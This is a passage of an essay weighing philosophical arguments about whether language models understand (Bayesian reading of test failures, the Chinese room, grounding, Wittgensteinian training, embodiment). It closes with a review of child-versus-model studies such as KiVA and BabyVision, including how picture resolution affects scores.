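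Millière and Rathkopf think researchers have become more careful about interpreting models' successes than their failures. They suspect this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human abilities in machines without enough evidence. They consider the opposite tendency a bias too, and call it anthropocentric. It includes overlooking auxiliary factors and denying that a model has a capacity merely because its method isn't human. For example, a network with a general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way.

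They accept that research has to start from human abilities, but want these to guide the search, not to be conditions that a machine must meet. They expect that researchers may eventually need new categories for what machines can do. This is a sensible way to study machines, but it makes comparing them with people harder. Once researchers redefine a capacity to fit a language model, it may no longer be the capacity that critics said the model lacked.

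### How much one failure should count

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to work this out. Let *C* mean that a model has some capacity and *F* that it fails a test of it. The probability that the model has the capacity, given that it has failed, is

P(*C* | *F*) = P(*F* | *C*) × P(*C*) ÷ [P(*F* | *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*F* | not *C*) × P(not *C*)].

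Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start with a 50% chance that a model has the capacity. A model without it would fail the test question 95% of the time and guess correctly the rest. A model with it would still fail 60% of the time, because the question's format is confusing. After one failure, the probability that the model has the capacity is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.475), or about 39%. That is far too high to conclude that the capacity is missing.

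Now suppose the testers add a good control, such as a format that the model has already handled without trouble. A model with the capacity would then fail only 5% of the time, while a model without it would fail as often as before. After one failure, the estimated probability that the model has the capacity becomes 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.475), which is 5%. Even if the wrong answer is the same in both cases, it is much stronger evidence in the second because a capable model would rarely give it.

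Repeating the uncontrolled test is not a substitute for a control. Five failures would lower the estimate to about 9% if they were independent. But if a confusing format caused the first failure, it will probably cause the others too, and five failures will then provide little more evidence than one. This is a reason to be cautious about a model's low scores on large collections of similar questions.

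A control can also give a model too much help. Keller and Eisenmann discuss stories by Ullman in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate" but is transparent, so the character can see what is inside. GPT-3.5 often failed to take this into account. Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared when they spelled out what followed from details such as the transparency of the bag. They concluded that the model lacked knowledge of the world, not the ability to represent beliefs. They may be right, but a hint like this could also help a model with no idea of belief. If a model with the capacity passed 95% of the time after the hint, and a model without it passed 90% of the time, a pass would raise the estimated probability that a model has the capacity only from 50% to 51%.

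Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in their book *Going Whole Hog* that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions. In their view, it is a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system lacks cognitive capacities. They point out that children give irrelevant answers, make things up and burst into tears, yet nobody doubts that children have minds. They also imagine aliens with perfect memories who infer that people have no minds because people cannot recall what happened 742 days ago.

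The aliens go wrong because they assume that any creature with a mind would almost certainly pass their test. A failure should still make us at least slightly less confident that a creature has a capacity whenever failure is more likely without the capacity than with it. With children, we start out so confident that this makes no practical difference. If we were already 99% sure that a child had some capacity, a failure on the uncontrolled test above would leave us about 98% sure. We have a great deal of other evidence about children, and it is reasonable to judge their mistakes in light of it. We know less about a new kind of machine, so the same mistake can reasonably change our estimate more.

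### From success to capacity

The same arithmetic applies to success. On the uncontrolled test, a model with the capacity passes 40% of the time and a model without it 5%, so one pass would raise the estimate from 50% to 89%. A pass is weaker evidence when a model without the capacity has another way to pass. If the questions and answers were in its training data, such a model might pass 80% of the time, and a model with the capacity 95%, so a pass would raise the estimate only to 54%. Models can also use shortcuts other than memorised answers. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, which is sceptical despite its title, describes a system that had learned to recognise skin cancer from photographs. It relied heavily on whether there was a ruler in the picture, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

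When a person succeeds at one task, we usually infer that they can do others. Someone who can summarise a legal judgment can probably also follow a conversation and count to twenty. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports that Rodney Brooks, who built the robot Cog, warns against making this inference about machines. Abilities that tend to occur together in people need not do so in machines, as when a model can do research mathematics but miscounts mugs. The same caution applies to failures. An adult who could not count four mugs would probably have serious difficulties with much else, but we cannot assume this of a model.

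Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test that Turing proposed, in which judges talk to a person and a program and then decide which is human. In their results, published in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. Imitating a person in a short conversation is a real ability, but a program can be convincing for many reasons, and judges can be wrong about which of them indicate intelligence.

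Chen, Belkin, Danks and the linguist Leon Bergen, all at the University of California San Diego, go much further. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 article in *Nature*, they answer yes. They argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what we observe. We infer that other people are intelligent from their conversation and their ability to solve problems, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. The four propose to treat machines in the same way.

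Erika Johnson, writing for the authors' university, summarises the evidence as three levels of difficulty. The lowest includes basic literacy and passing a Turing test. The expert level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several subjects. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. The authors hold that the best models have reached the first two levels and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on weaker evidence. They do not think general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of everything or a mind that works as ours does.

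The argument is strong against people who demand from a machine what no human could deliver, but it depends on what "general intelligence" means. The paper uses a common definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It calls the objection that models have no bodies an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, found this puzzling, because the paper's own definition takes humans as its measure and some of what humans do involves controlling a body. In the same comments, Will Conner complained that the paper dismisses just as quickly the objection that general intelligence requires forming one's own goals. The paper's answer to that objection is that the oracle at Delphi would be intelligent if it gave accurate answers whenever anyone asked, even if it never started anything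 itself.

A system could also do almost all human tasks and still lack a particular capacity that every child has. One reply to the complaint that models need far more data than children is that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. This is true of the level reached, but it does not answer the teachability objection, which is about whether a model can keep learning once it is in use.

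### Does it matter how the system came about?

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, attacked the definition itself in the discussion at Daily Nous. He used a thought experiment usually credited to Ned Block, who published it in 1981. In it, programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length, and a machine looks up the conversation so far and types the next line from the list. The machine would converse as well as a person, but it only looks up replies, and any intelligence in them belongs to the programmers.

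Nobody could build such a machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers this beside the point, and he is right if the question is how to define intelligence. If intelligence simply meant producing the right behaviour, the machine would be intelligent even though it is impossible to build. But in an inference to the best explanation we compare only explanations that could actually be true, which rules out a table larger than the universe. Maudlin adds that language models have now shown that an unintelligent system with mostly good output need not be so large, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

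A model might use a smaller table for some tasks. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Millière and Rathkopf say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a new sum. A tester therefore needs new cases. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than a network with a trillion weights could store one by one. If such a network reliably adds randomly chosen pairs without a calculator, it must be using some method. Conversation is harder to check this way because it is much harder to find questions that are certainly new.

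Maudlin's other argument is more damaging to Chen and colleagues. We attribute intelligence to other people because we have reason to think that they produce their answers in much the way we produce ours, so it matters that the answers come from a human being without a phone. Maudlin points out that a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but it would not be if we knew that many people were working hard to make convincing imitations. He thinks it is no more biased to consider that a language model was built by engineers, and did not grow up or go to school, than it would be to look more closely at those apples. He would more readily accept the same behaviour as a sign of intelligence in an alien made of silicon, because the alien would presumably have evolved.

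In the earlier calculation, a system's origin affects how likely it is to succeed without the capacity. A person who doesn't understand physics will rarely write a good essay on it unaided, but a system trained on thousands of such essays might, so its essay is weaker evidence of understanding. Maudlin is right that treating the two differently is not prejudice. But by the same principle, we must take account of everything we know about a model's failures, including how it receives letters and how much it may write before answering, so the principle supports Millière and Rathkopf as much as the sceptics. Turing cited a machine's lack of schooling as a reason to discount its failures, and Maudlin cites it as a reason to discount its successes. They can both be right, in which case tests of untaught machines settle less than either side would like. It is unclear how far today's models count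 as untaught, given what is in their training data.

*Nature* also printed a letter titled "Statistical approximation is not general intelligence". As a slogan, the title is another case of the redescription fallacy. Cappelen and Dever make the same objection to calling a language model "just autocomplete": Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. A sceptic has to show either that the statistical description leaves nothing out or that no system that fits the description could be intelligent.

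One way to fill the gap appears in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, where philosophers and others discussed the *Nature* article. One commenter argued that there are strong theoretical reasons to think that language models only interpolate, meaning that they fill in between examples they have seen and cannot go beyond them, but thought that most human work, even in science, is interpolation too. Another, who had written reviews of the research with Millière, answered that the distinction is hard to apply. When inputs vary in very many ways, practically every new input lies outside the range of the training examples, so networks extrapolate all the time by the usual definition. This commenter also mentioned studies of how models pick up new patterns from their context, which would be hard to describe as interpolation. If that is right, "statistical approximation"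 is too vague to define the limits of what models can do, and sceptics would do better to name particular tasks.

Cappelen and Dever reach a stronger conclusion than Chen and colleagues do, from less evidence. They start with everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers the question "What is the capital of France?" They then add plausible connections between mental states: whoever answers a question knows something, whoever knows something believes it, and so on, until they have attributed a complete set of beliefs, goals and intentions to the model. The later steps are hard to reject once the first is accepted, so a sceptic will reject the first and say that ChatGPT answers questions only in the sense that a calculator does. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to arguing that saying ChatGPT understands and answers questions is neither metaphor nor pretence. Even if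 they are right about how people use these words, ordinary usage is weak evidence about what goes on inside a language model, because that usage developed without such machines in mind.

### The sceptics' tests applied to people

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote a comic dialogue in which humans are judged the way language models usually are. Part of it appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *God, … Some of Your Early Work on Neural Networks Was Genuinely Groundbreaking, …*. God is proud of his humans, but Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, says they don't understand mathematics, even though they can give correct answers in controlled situations. He tested a man who could solve an easy problem of a kind he knew from school but was hopelessly confused by an unfamiliar problem that required the same operation. God blames the architecture. He says that humans can hold only about seven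 items in mind without a scratchpad, and that Iblis should have let the man use "Thinking Mode". Iblis, who has also asked a woman with a PhD to draw a map of Europe from memory, concludes that humans are bullshitters by nature.

The dialogue parodies an argument and, in doing so, tests its form. If failing an unfamiliar version of a problem proved a lack of understanding, most people would not understand the mathematics they learned at school. A sceptic who rejects this conclusion has to add a claim specific to models, such as that they fail far more often or that they still fail with a scratchpad. The excuses God makes for the man are also fair, and anyone who accepts them should accept them for a model in the same position.

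The parody gives no reason to believe that models understand mathematics, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. It also doesn't show that people and models make their mistakes for the same reasons. Readers laugh at Iblis because they already know that people understand things, from a lifetime of other evidence, and they have no such knowledge about machines. The woman with the PhD could also draw a much better map after a week with an atlas. Unlike most deployed models, she could still remember most of it a month later without notes.

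## Arguments that training on text cannot produce human understanding

Some critics argue that a language model could not understand anything, even if all its answers were correct, because of what a program is or how a model learns. If they are right, the argument from teaching is irrelevant, because no amount of teaching could make such a system understand.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who hear this conclude that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, and Schank's program could give the same answer. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

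Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. Following the rules, he identifies the symbols by their shapes alone and hands out other symbols in response. Unknown to him, the batches contain background information, a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. In the Chinese case he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

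Searle's argument assumes that a program consists entirely of operations on symbols identified by their shape, and that a person could carry out any such operations without knowing what the symbols mean. Defenders of machine understanding often accept both premises but reply that the man following the rules is only one part of a system, which also includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

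That answer is weaker than it looks, because a process that a person carries out can have an ability of which the person is unaware. If the man had memorised a chess program in the same way, with the moves in a code he could not read, he could beat strong players without knowing that he was playing chess. Searle would say that understanding is different, because the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. But the dispute is about whether a system that can answer any question about hamburgers knows what the word refers to. The central disagreement is over functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, whatever material plays that role. Searle meant to refute functionalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room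 Argument* explains, but a convinced functionalist will still hold that the system understands Chinese.

Searle considered the brain a machine that thinks, and he allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers might think too. He denied only that a program could be enough by itself, and his argument doesn't depend on how the program came about. He discussed a program that imitates every nerve connection in a Chinese speaker's brain, and replied by imagining a man who reproduces the same pattern with water pipes and valves. His argument therefore applies to a neural network as much as to Schank's rules, and would apply to a perfect simulation of a well-taught child.

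Searle's Chinese room argument gives no reason to expect mistakes, since Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. It therefore does not support a critic who thinks that models miscount mugs because they do not understand what mugs are. If cognition is what a system can do with information, the room has all the cognition it needs to discuss stories in Chinese. Searle thinks it lacks intentionality, the feature of mental states that makes them about something.

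### The octopus and the problem of grounding

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a learner given only the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks and sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) retells their parable. Two people stranded on separate islands talk over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows nothing of life on land taps the cable and learns to predict their replies with increasing accuracy. In Bender and Koller's view, it would never grasp what the words mean, however good its predictions became. Harnad had raised a similar problem in 1990 with a learner who has only a dictionary, in which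 every definition leads to more unknown words.

Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller expected the lack of meaning to show in behaviour. In their story, an islander facing an angry bear asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer. Language models have done better than this would suggest. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google describes telling the LaMDA model that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke". Asked what broke, LaMDA answered that it was the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on the bowling ball, LaMDA answered that the violin had broken. A few exchanges chosen by an enthusiast prove little, and the web is full of stories about broken bottles. But the abundance of such stories also points to a weakness in the parable, because a model's training text describes most things that people have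 thought worth describing, far more than the octopus hears from two people chatting.

Some philosophers deny that meaning has to come from outside language. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) traces one version of this idea to linguists of the 1950s, who proposed that we can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. Later programs used these contexts to represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, and that text is rich evidence of such roles. The phrase "perpetual motion machine", for example, has a clear meaning although it refers to nothing.

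Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey describes difficulties with the theory. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, then any change of opinion could change the meaning of every word. It is also unclear whether a record of which words occur together amounts to an understanding of which claims follow from others. "Hot" and "cold", for example, appear in similar contexts, but describing something as hot rules out describing it as cold. Ned Block, who developed the theory, also required the network of concepts to connect to perception and action, and a model with only text has neither in any straightforward sense.

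Other philosophers accept that words must connect with the world but deny that each speaker has to make the connection. People today can refer to Shakespeare without having met him, even if they are wrong about nearly everything he did, because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view, which is a form of externalism. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies it to language models. The words in the training text have a history that connects them to the world, so the words in the output may refer too, even if the model has no access to that history.

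*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the opposite view. It points out that for Kripke a speaker borrows a name's reference only by intending to use the name as others do, and that it is doubtful a model intends anything. Koch answers that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can be enough without the intention, citing cases in which people refer to something involuntarily.

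Even if Koch or Pepp is right about a model's words, it doesn't follow that the model understands them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a model's output can inherit its meaning from human text, much as a library's books have meaning even though the library doesn't understand them. They extend this to n-gram models, simple programs that choose each word based on how often it followed the last few words in a corpus. Hardly anyone thinks that such a program understands English. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a related worry that externalism makes reference look like merely a historical connection between an output and an object.

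Lederman and Mahowald also describe a case that inheritance cannot easily explain. A model can draw a figure out of typed characters and name its parts. Nobody had used those names for those parts before, so the training text cannot have supplied the reference. They suggest that if the best explanation of such behaviour includes an intention to name something, we may attribute that intention to the model. Pepp prefers to explain it by a more primitive ability to have a particular object in mind. Either way, the library comparison does not seem to account for everything a model does.

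Gomes and Shyam question whether knowledge requires direct contact with its object. Nobody has been to the centre of the Sun, but physicists know a good deal about it because they can use earlier knowledge as evidence. They add that human texts mirror the world in many ways and so contain knowledge about it. This is a good reply to anyone who says that knowledge always requires direct contact. It is less satisfying as an account of how the octopus could begin to understand words, since a physicist who reads a paper already knows what many of its words refer to.

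Many of today's models have another possible starting point, because they learn from images and can act through tools such as computer programs and robot arms. Bender and Koller's premise that the learner gets only form does not apply to these models. But Searle had already considered a robot with a camera and motors. He imagined himself inside it, receiving symbols from the camera without knowing where they came from, and concluded that they added no understanding. His reply has the same weakness as before, since he is again only a part of the system. But it explains why people can agree that a model processes pictures and still disagree about whether it understands "mug".

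Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a system needs neither pictures nor a body to represent the world, and that having them is not enough. On their view, as reported by Millière and Buckner, an internal state represents the world if training selected it because it keeps track of the world. Pretraining may not select such states, because it rewards only predicting the next token correctly. Fine-tuning on human preferences can, because raters favour factually accurate answers. Raters can reward only what they believe to be accurate, but the selected states need not therefore track raters' opinions instead of the world. Schoolteachers also mark according to what they believe, and we do not conclude that their pupils learn only about them.

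### Training and taking part in a practice

A different argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy and starts from how adults teach children. A small child cannot yet ask what a word means, so explaining it would not help. Adults point, say the word, encourage and correct, and the child comes to react as they do. Wittgenstein called this training *Abrichtung*, the ordinary German word for training a dog. According to *Lost in Translation*, the word can suggest breaking an animal's will, and German speakers would not use it of children. Interpreters disagree about how literally he meant it. But if human language begins with this kind of training, the fact that a machine was only trained is not by itself a reason to deny that it understands.

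Valeri (2025) argues in *Bring Me an Apple!* that, for Wittgenstein, training is only the beginning of learning. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 but, on reaching 1000, continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012, sincerely believing that he is going on in the same way. No finite set of examples rules out this reading of the rule. Most people continue as their teachers do because they share natural reactions and customs, part of what Wittgenstein called a form of life. With experience they also learn to sense when a rule needs rethinking, as when someone asked to fetch an apple wonders whether a glass one would do.

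A network also learns from a finite set of examples, and it does not share a child's natural reactions. It might therefore continue as people do in familiar cases but diverge from them, as the pupil does, in unfamiliar ones. This is a good reason to test models on unfamiliar cases, but it does not prove that they must fail, because Wittgenstein saw no guarantee that children would succeed either.

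Wilfrid Sellars and John McDowell connected upbringing with thought itself. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argued that calling something knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", in which people justify what they say, and does not merely describe a person's state. A thermometer responds reliably to cold, but it cannot defend its reading or draw a conclusion from it. McDowell argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that humans are born mere animals and become thinkers through upbringing, chiefly by learning a language and with it a tradition of what counts as a reason for what. A critic of language models can add that a corpus contains millions of written reasons, but that training on it does not make a model a participant in the practice of giving them.

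McDowell and the defenders of the argument from teaching agree that a human mind gets much of its ability from other people. On McDowell's view, though, if people haven't brought a machine up, that would be a reason to doubt that it is a thinker at all, even when it succeeds. This argument applies to existing models but not to every possible one, since it doesn't rule out that people could bring a machine up.

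Developers do correct their models, and philosophers could disagree about whether this makes the models part of the practice. In *Wittgenstein says*, Franke argues that ChatGPT does not speak English in the full sense. If people had developed language only to make the next word predictable, he points out, they would have done best to say nothing or repeat one word. People use language to inform, promise and greet, and a model that produces "hi" does not greet anyone. Fine-tuning teaches it to act as a helpful assistant, which is only one of the many things people do with words.

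Franke proposes testing whether a model knows when to say nothing, which is part of conversation, and shows one exchange in which ChatGPT fails. This failure is poor evidence, because a chatbot's makers design it to reply at every turn. LaMDA did sometimes return a blank, but only because a filter had rejected all of its twenty or so candidate answers, not because it judged that silence was appropriate. Franke's point about promises is stronger, because a promise commits the speaker to something later, and a model that forgets the conversation cannot keep it.

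The case for participation starts with the same fine-tuning. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, human correction sets a standard by which a model's internal states can be right or wrong. Cappelen and Dever would go further, since they hold that ChatGPT answers questions and therefore has beliefs. A defender could also point out that parents ask toddlers "why did you do that?" long before they can answer well, and that toddlers learn to give reasons partly because adults treat them as if they already could.

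When people correct a model by rating its answers, the ratings change its weights without giving it a reason. In conversation, a user can give a reason and the model can withdraw its claim, which looks much more like taking part in an exchange of reasons. To know whether it is, we would have to check whether the model gives way to good reasons more readily than to bad ones. Even if it does, most models will not carry the corrected view into the next conversation, so they cannot stand by a claim, revise it and answer for it over time as a person does. Understood this way, the argument from Sellars and McDowell is a version of the teachability objection, and better memory or continual learning could weaken it.

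### Goals, stakes and bodies

Some critics object that nothing matters to a language model. The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers don't give a damn. A child who misjudges a step falls over, and it connects words like "hot" and "mine" with what it fears and wants. These critics argue that because a model has no body to hurt and nothing to gain, words cannot mean to it what they mean to us.

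Whether models have goals depends on what counts as a goal. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Patrick Butlin, who counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help to achieve something over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this standard. To have desires, Butlin argues, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning, whereas designers specify most models' goals. Leonard Dung treats agency as having several dimensions. In 2024 he rated models low on autonomy, because they waited for prompts, and low on effect on the physical world. Models have steered robots since then, so at least the second rating is out of date.

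A system can reason without having a stake in the outcome. A navigation program finds a route without wanting to arrive, and we prefer judges who have nothing to gain from a case. A stake matters more for responsibility and feeling. A promise is worth having partly because we can blame the person who breaks it, and a creature that cannot suffer has nothing to fear from a hot stove. Neither point shows that a model could not work out that the stove will burn a child's hand. To make this an argument about cognition, a critic would have to name something that only a creature with a stake can work out.

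A similar question is whether a model can understand sensations without a body. Agüera y Arcas quotes Helen Keller's description of colours, which she knew only through language and her other senses. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek, and she distinguished the lively brown of earth from the brown of withered hands. He compares this with LaMDA, which claimed to have a sense of smell and named rain as a favourite. Keller's example shows how much language can convey about a sense that someone lacks. But she could draw on warmth, touch and smell to understand colours, while LaMDA had no senses at all. Its claim to smell things was false, which shows that a model can have the associations that go with a sensation and still describe itself wrongly.

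A body also lets a child experiment. A child can push a cup to see whether it falls, while a corpus contains only what other people reported about cups. Mitchell and Krakauer write that human concepts make it possible, among other things, to intervene in the world and test hypotheses. Agüera y Arcas accepts that embodiment, along with inborn knowledge, emotion and active teaching, may partly explain why people learn from so much less data, but he does not consider it a precondition for intelligence. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is also experimenting, though in a much narrower world. The argument from embodiment therefore supports claims about how efficiently a system learns and about skills such as doing laundry, so Chen and colleagues were too quick to dismiss it as bias. But it does not establish that a system without a body cannot understand anything.

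### What argument can settle without experiment

Argument alone can show that an inference fails. People today can refer to Shakespeare without having had contact with him, which refutes the claim that a word can refer to something only if its user has had contact with it. Argument can also establish limits when it is a proof, such as Merrill and Sabharwal's proof about what a transformer cannot do in one pass, but those limits hold only under the conditions the proof assumes.

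A definition can also settle the question. If understanding requires the causal powers of a brain, as Searle thought, then no program understands anything merely by running, whatever its test results. His conclusion therefore cannot explain why a model fails at one task and succeeds at another. Bender and Koller, by contrast, predicted that the octopus could not answer a particular request, so evidence could count against their argument.

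A philosopher who runs no experiments can draw on a model's design, training objective and training data, but not on what the network has become through training. Those facts rarely determine whether the model has a particular capacity. The tradition of Wittgenstein, Sellars and McDowell is more useful for deciding what to look for than for deciding whether a model has it. Someone who has understood a correction can apply it to cases the teacher never mentioned, explain why it was right, and remember it the following week. Finding out whether a given model can do the same requires trying to teach it something.

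## Children and models given the same tasks

Small children are useful for comparison because they have had almost no schooling. If a model fails at something they can do, a lack of lessons is a much weaker explanation for the failure. The comparison doesn't refute the argument from teaching, since even a three-year-old has had years of experience and a good deal of informal teaching, but it narrows down which lessons the model could be missing.

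### Improvised tools and changing toys

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how children learn, and her group ran two of the best-known comparisons. In the earlier one, published in 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik gave people and language models problems in which the usual tool was missing. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Rulers and compasses belong together, but a ruler is little help in drawing a circle, whereas one can trace round the bottom of a teapot. Children aged three to seven and adults usually chose the useful object. The models did fairly well at identifying which objects belong together but were worse than people at choosing the useful one. They were early models that worked from text alone, so the result does not measure current ability.

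Each trial in *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) shows pictures of a toy or household object before and after a change. The object changes colour, grows or shrinks, rotates, or flips into its mirror image, or the number of objects goes up or down by one or two. The participant answers up to three multiple-choice questions: what kind of change it was, exactly how the object changed, and which of three pictures shows the same change made to a different object. Guessing would give 25% on the first question and 33% on the other two. A participant who gets the first question wrong skips the second but still answers the third.

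The 42 children were aged three to five, with an average age of just over four, and each did ten trials, two for each kind of change. The 250 adults covered all 1,400 changes between them, while four models each did the full set: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4V, and the open models LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. The models were often good at naming the kind of change, and three of them beat the children at recognising changes of colour and rotation. The models did worse at describing the change exactly, and worse still at choosing the right picture. The best model, o1, handled colour and size fairly well but did worse than the children on number and reflection.

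The children scored well above chance at all three steps. The models still failed with number, rotation and reflection when the researchers told them the correct rule, so working out the rule was not their only difficulty. They also often gave different answers when the researchers repeated a trial. But the newest of these models dates from December 2024, so the scores come from an earlier generation.

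### BabyVision

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a broader collection of 388 questions about pictures. (This Chen is not the co-author of the *Nature* article.) The types of question come from textbooks for children under twelve and from tests of visual development. They include finding two identical figures, following a line through a tangle, counting stacked blocks and continuing a pattern. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 49.7% correctly, while GPT-5.2 answered 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 14.2%. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1%.

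Gemini 3 Pro got 20.5% of the block-counting questions right, and the adults got all of them right. In another puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini switched from one line to another at a crossing and matched two of the three items to the wrong bin.

Chen and colleagues also gave a shorter, 20-question version to 80 children from one school, twenty each aged three, six, ten and twelve. Each group had one 45-minute class period. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is about four questions, and twenty children from one school are a small sample of an age group.

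The paper's results contradict its summary's claim that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly. A model 20 points behind the six-year-olds can have scored at most 80%. The three-year-olds scored lower than that model, so on average they must have got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. It is also doubtful that all the tasks test abilities people have before they learn language, since the full set includes metro maps and unfolded cubes, and the adults got only 77.8% of the cube questions right.

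Scores on the full set rose quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, and the announcement, Kimi (2026), lists 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3. These scores are close to the adults' 94.1%, but the models could write and run Python programs while they worked, and the adults had no such help. The figures also come from Moonshot itself, some of whose staff helped write *BabyVision*. Since the children took only the short version, these scores don't show what age of child the models now match.

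### Could the models make out the pictures?

A model that accepts images cuts each one into patches and converts them into visual tokens, and fine detail can get lost. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ResVision*, tested how much this matters by changing the size of the pictures. Enlarging a picture adds no information, but it spreads the same detail over more tokens. If a fine pattern repeats *f* times per pixel and each token covers a width of *p* pixels, each token has to represent *pf* repetitions. Enlarging the picture *s* times in each dimension reduces this to *pf*/*s* but requires *s*² times as many tokens. Their program estimates how much fine detail a picture contains and chooses the smallest size at which the model should be able to represent it.

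They also let the models zoom in on parts of a picture. An enlarged detail is easier to see but harder to place. In one of their tests, a model that saw only the enlarged detail could correctly relate it to the whole scene 40% to 58% of the time, compared with 72% when it had the whole picture as well. In their full method, the model therefore gets the whole picture again with every enlarged detail. These are the results on BabyVision, in per cent:

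| Model | Original picture | Resized picture | Ordinary zoom tool | Resized, with zoom and whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55.1 | 74.1 | 59.4 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2 | 70.9 | 56.6 | 77.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5 | 60.1 | 51.6 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5 | 48.5 | 42.6 | 59.4 |

Resizing the pictures alone closed about half the gap between Kimi K3 and the adults, with the model's weights unchanged. Zhan and colleagues were testing their own method, but all four models improved by at least 14 points. BabyVision was therefore in large part measuring whether a model could make out the picture at the size it received. That is an auxiliary factor if the question is whether models can reason about shapes and paths. It is still a limitation, like poor eyesight, and the children did not need the pictures adjusted.

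Chen and colleagues had argued instead that models fail because they translate a picture into something like words before reasoning about it, and so lose whatever words express badly, such as the exact curve of a line. That may be part of the cause, but it can't be all of it, because the same models did much better when the pictures were larger, with no new way of reasoning.

Poor vision is not the whole explanation either. Zhan and colleagues drew strips of 6 to 20 objects, each strip ten tokens wide, and asked a Qwen model to count them. The model was right at least 93% of the time with fewer than ten objects, 26.7% of the time with exactly ten, and never with more. Yet a simple statistical program, trained on the visual tokens that the language part of the model received, recovered the number of objects on every test strip. That program may have relied on something correlated with number,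 such as the total amount of ink, but the tokens contained the information and the model failed to use it. Resizing the pictures also made little difference on CountQA, a separate counting test, where Kimi K3 scored 69.9% with the originals and 68.9% with the resized versions.

Yiu and colleagues did less to rule out poor perception of the pictures as the cause of the models' errors. They changed the background colour and slightly trimmed the edges of the pictures for one of the weaker models, but its results didn't improve. These small changes don't show whether much larger pictures would have helped.

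### Instructions, practice and demonstrations

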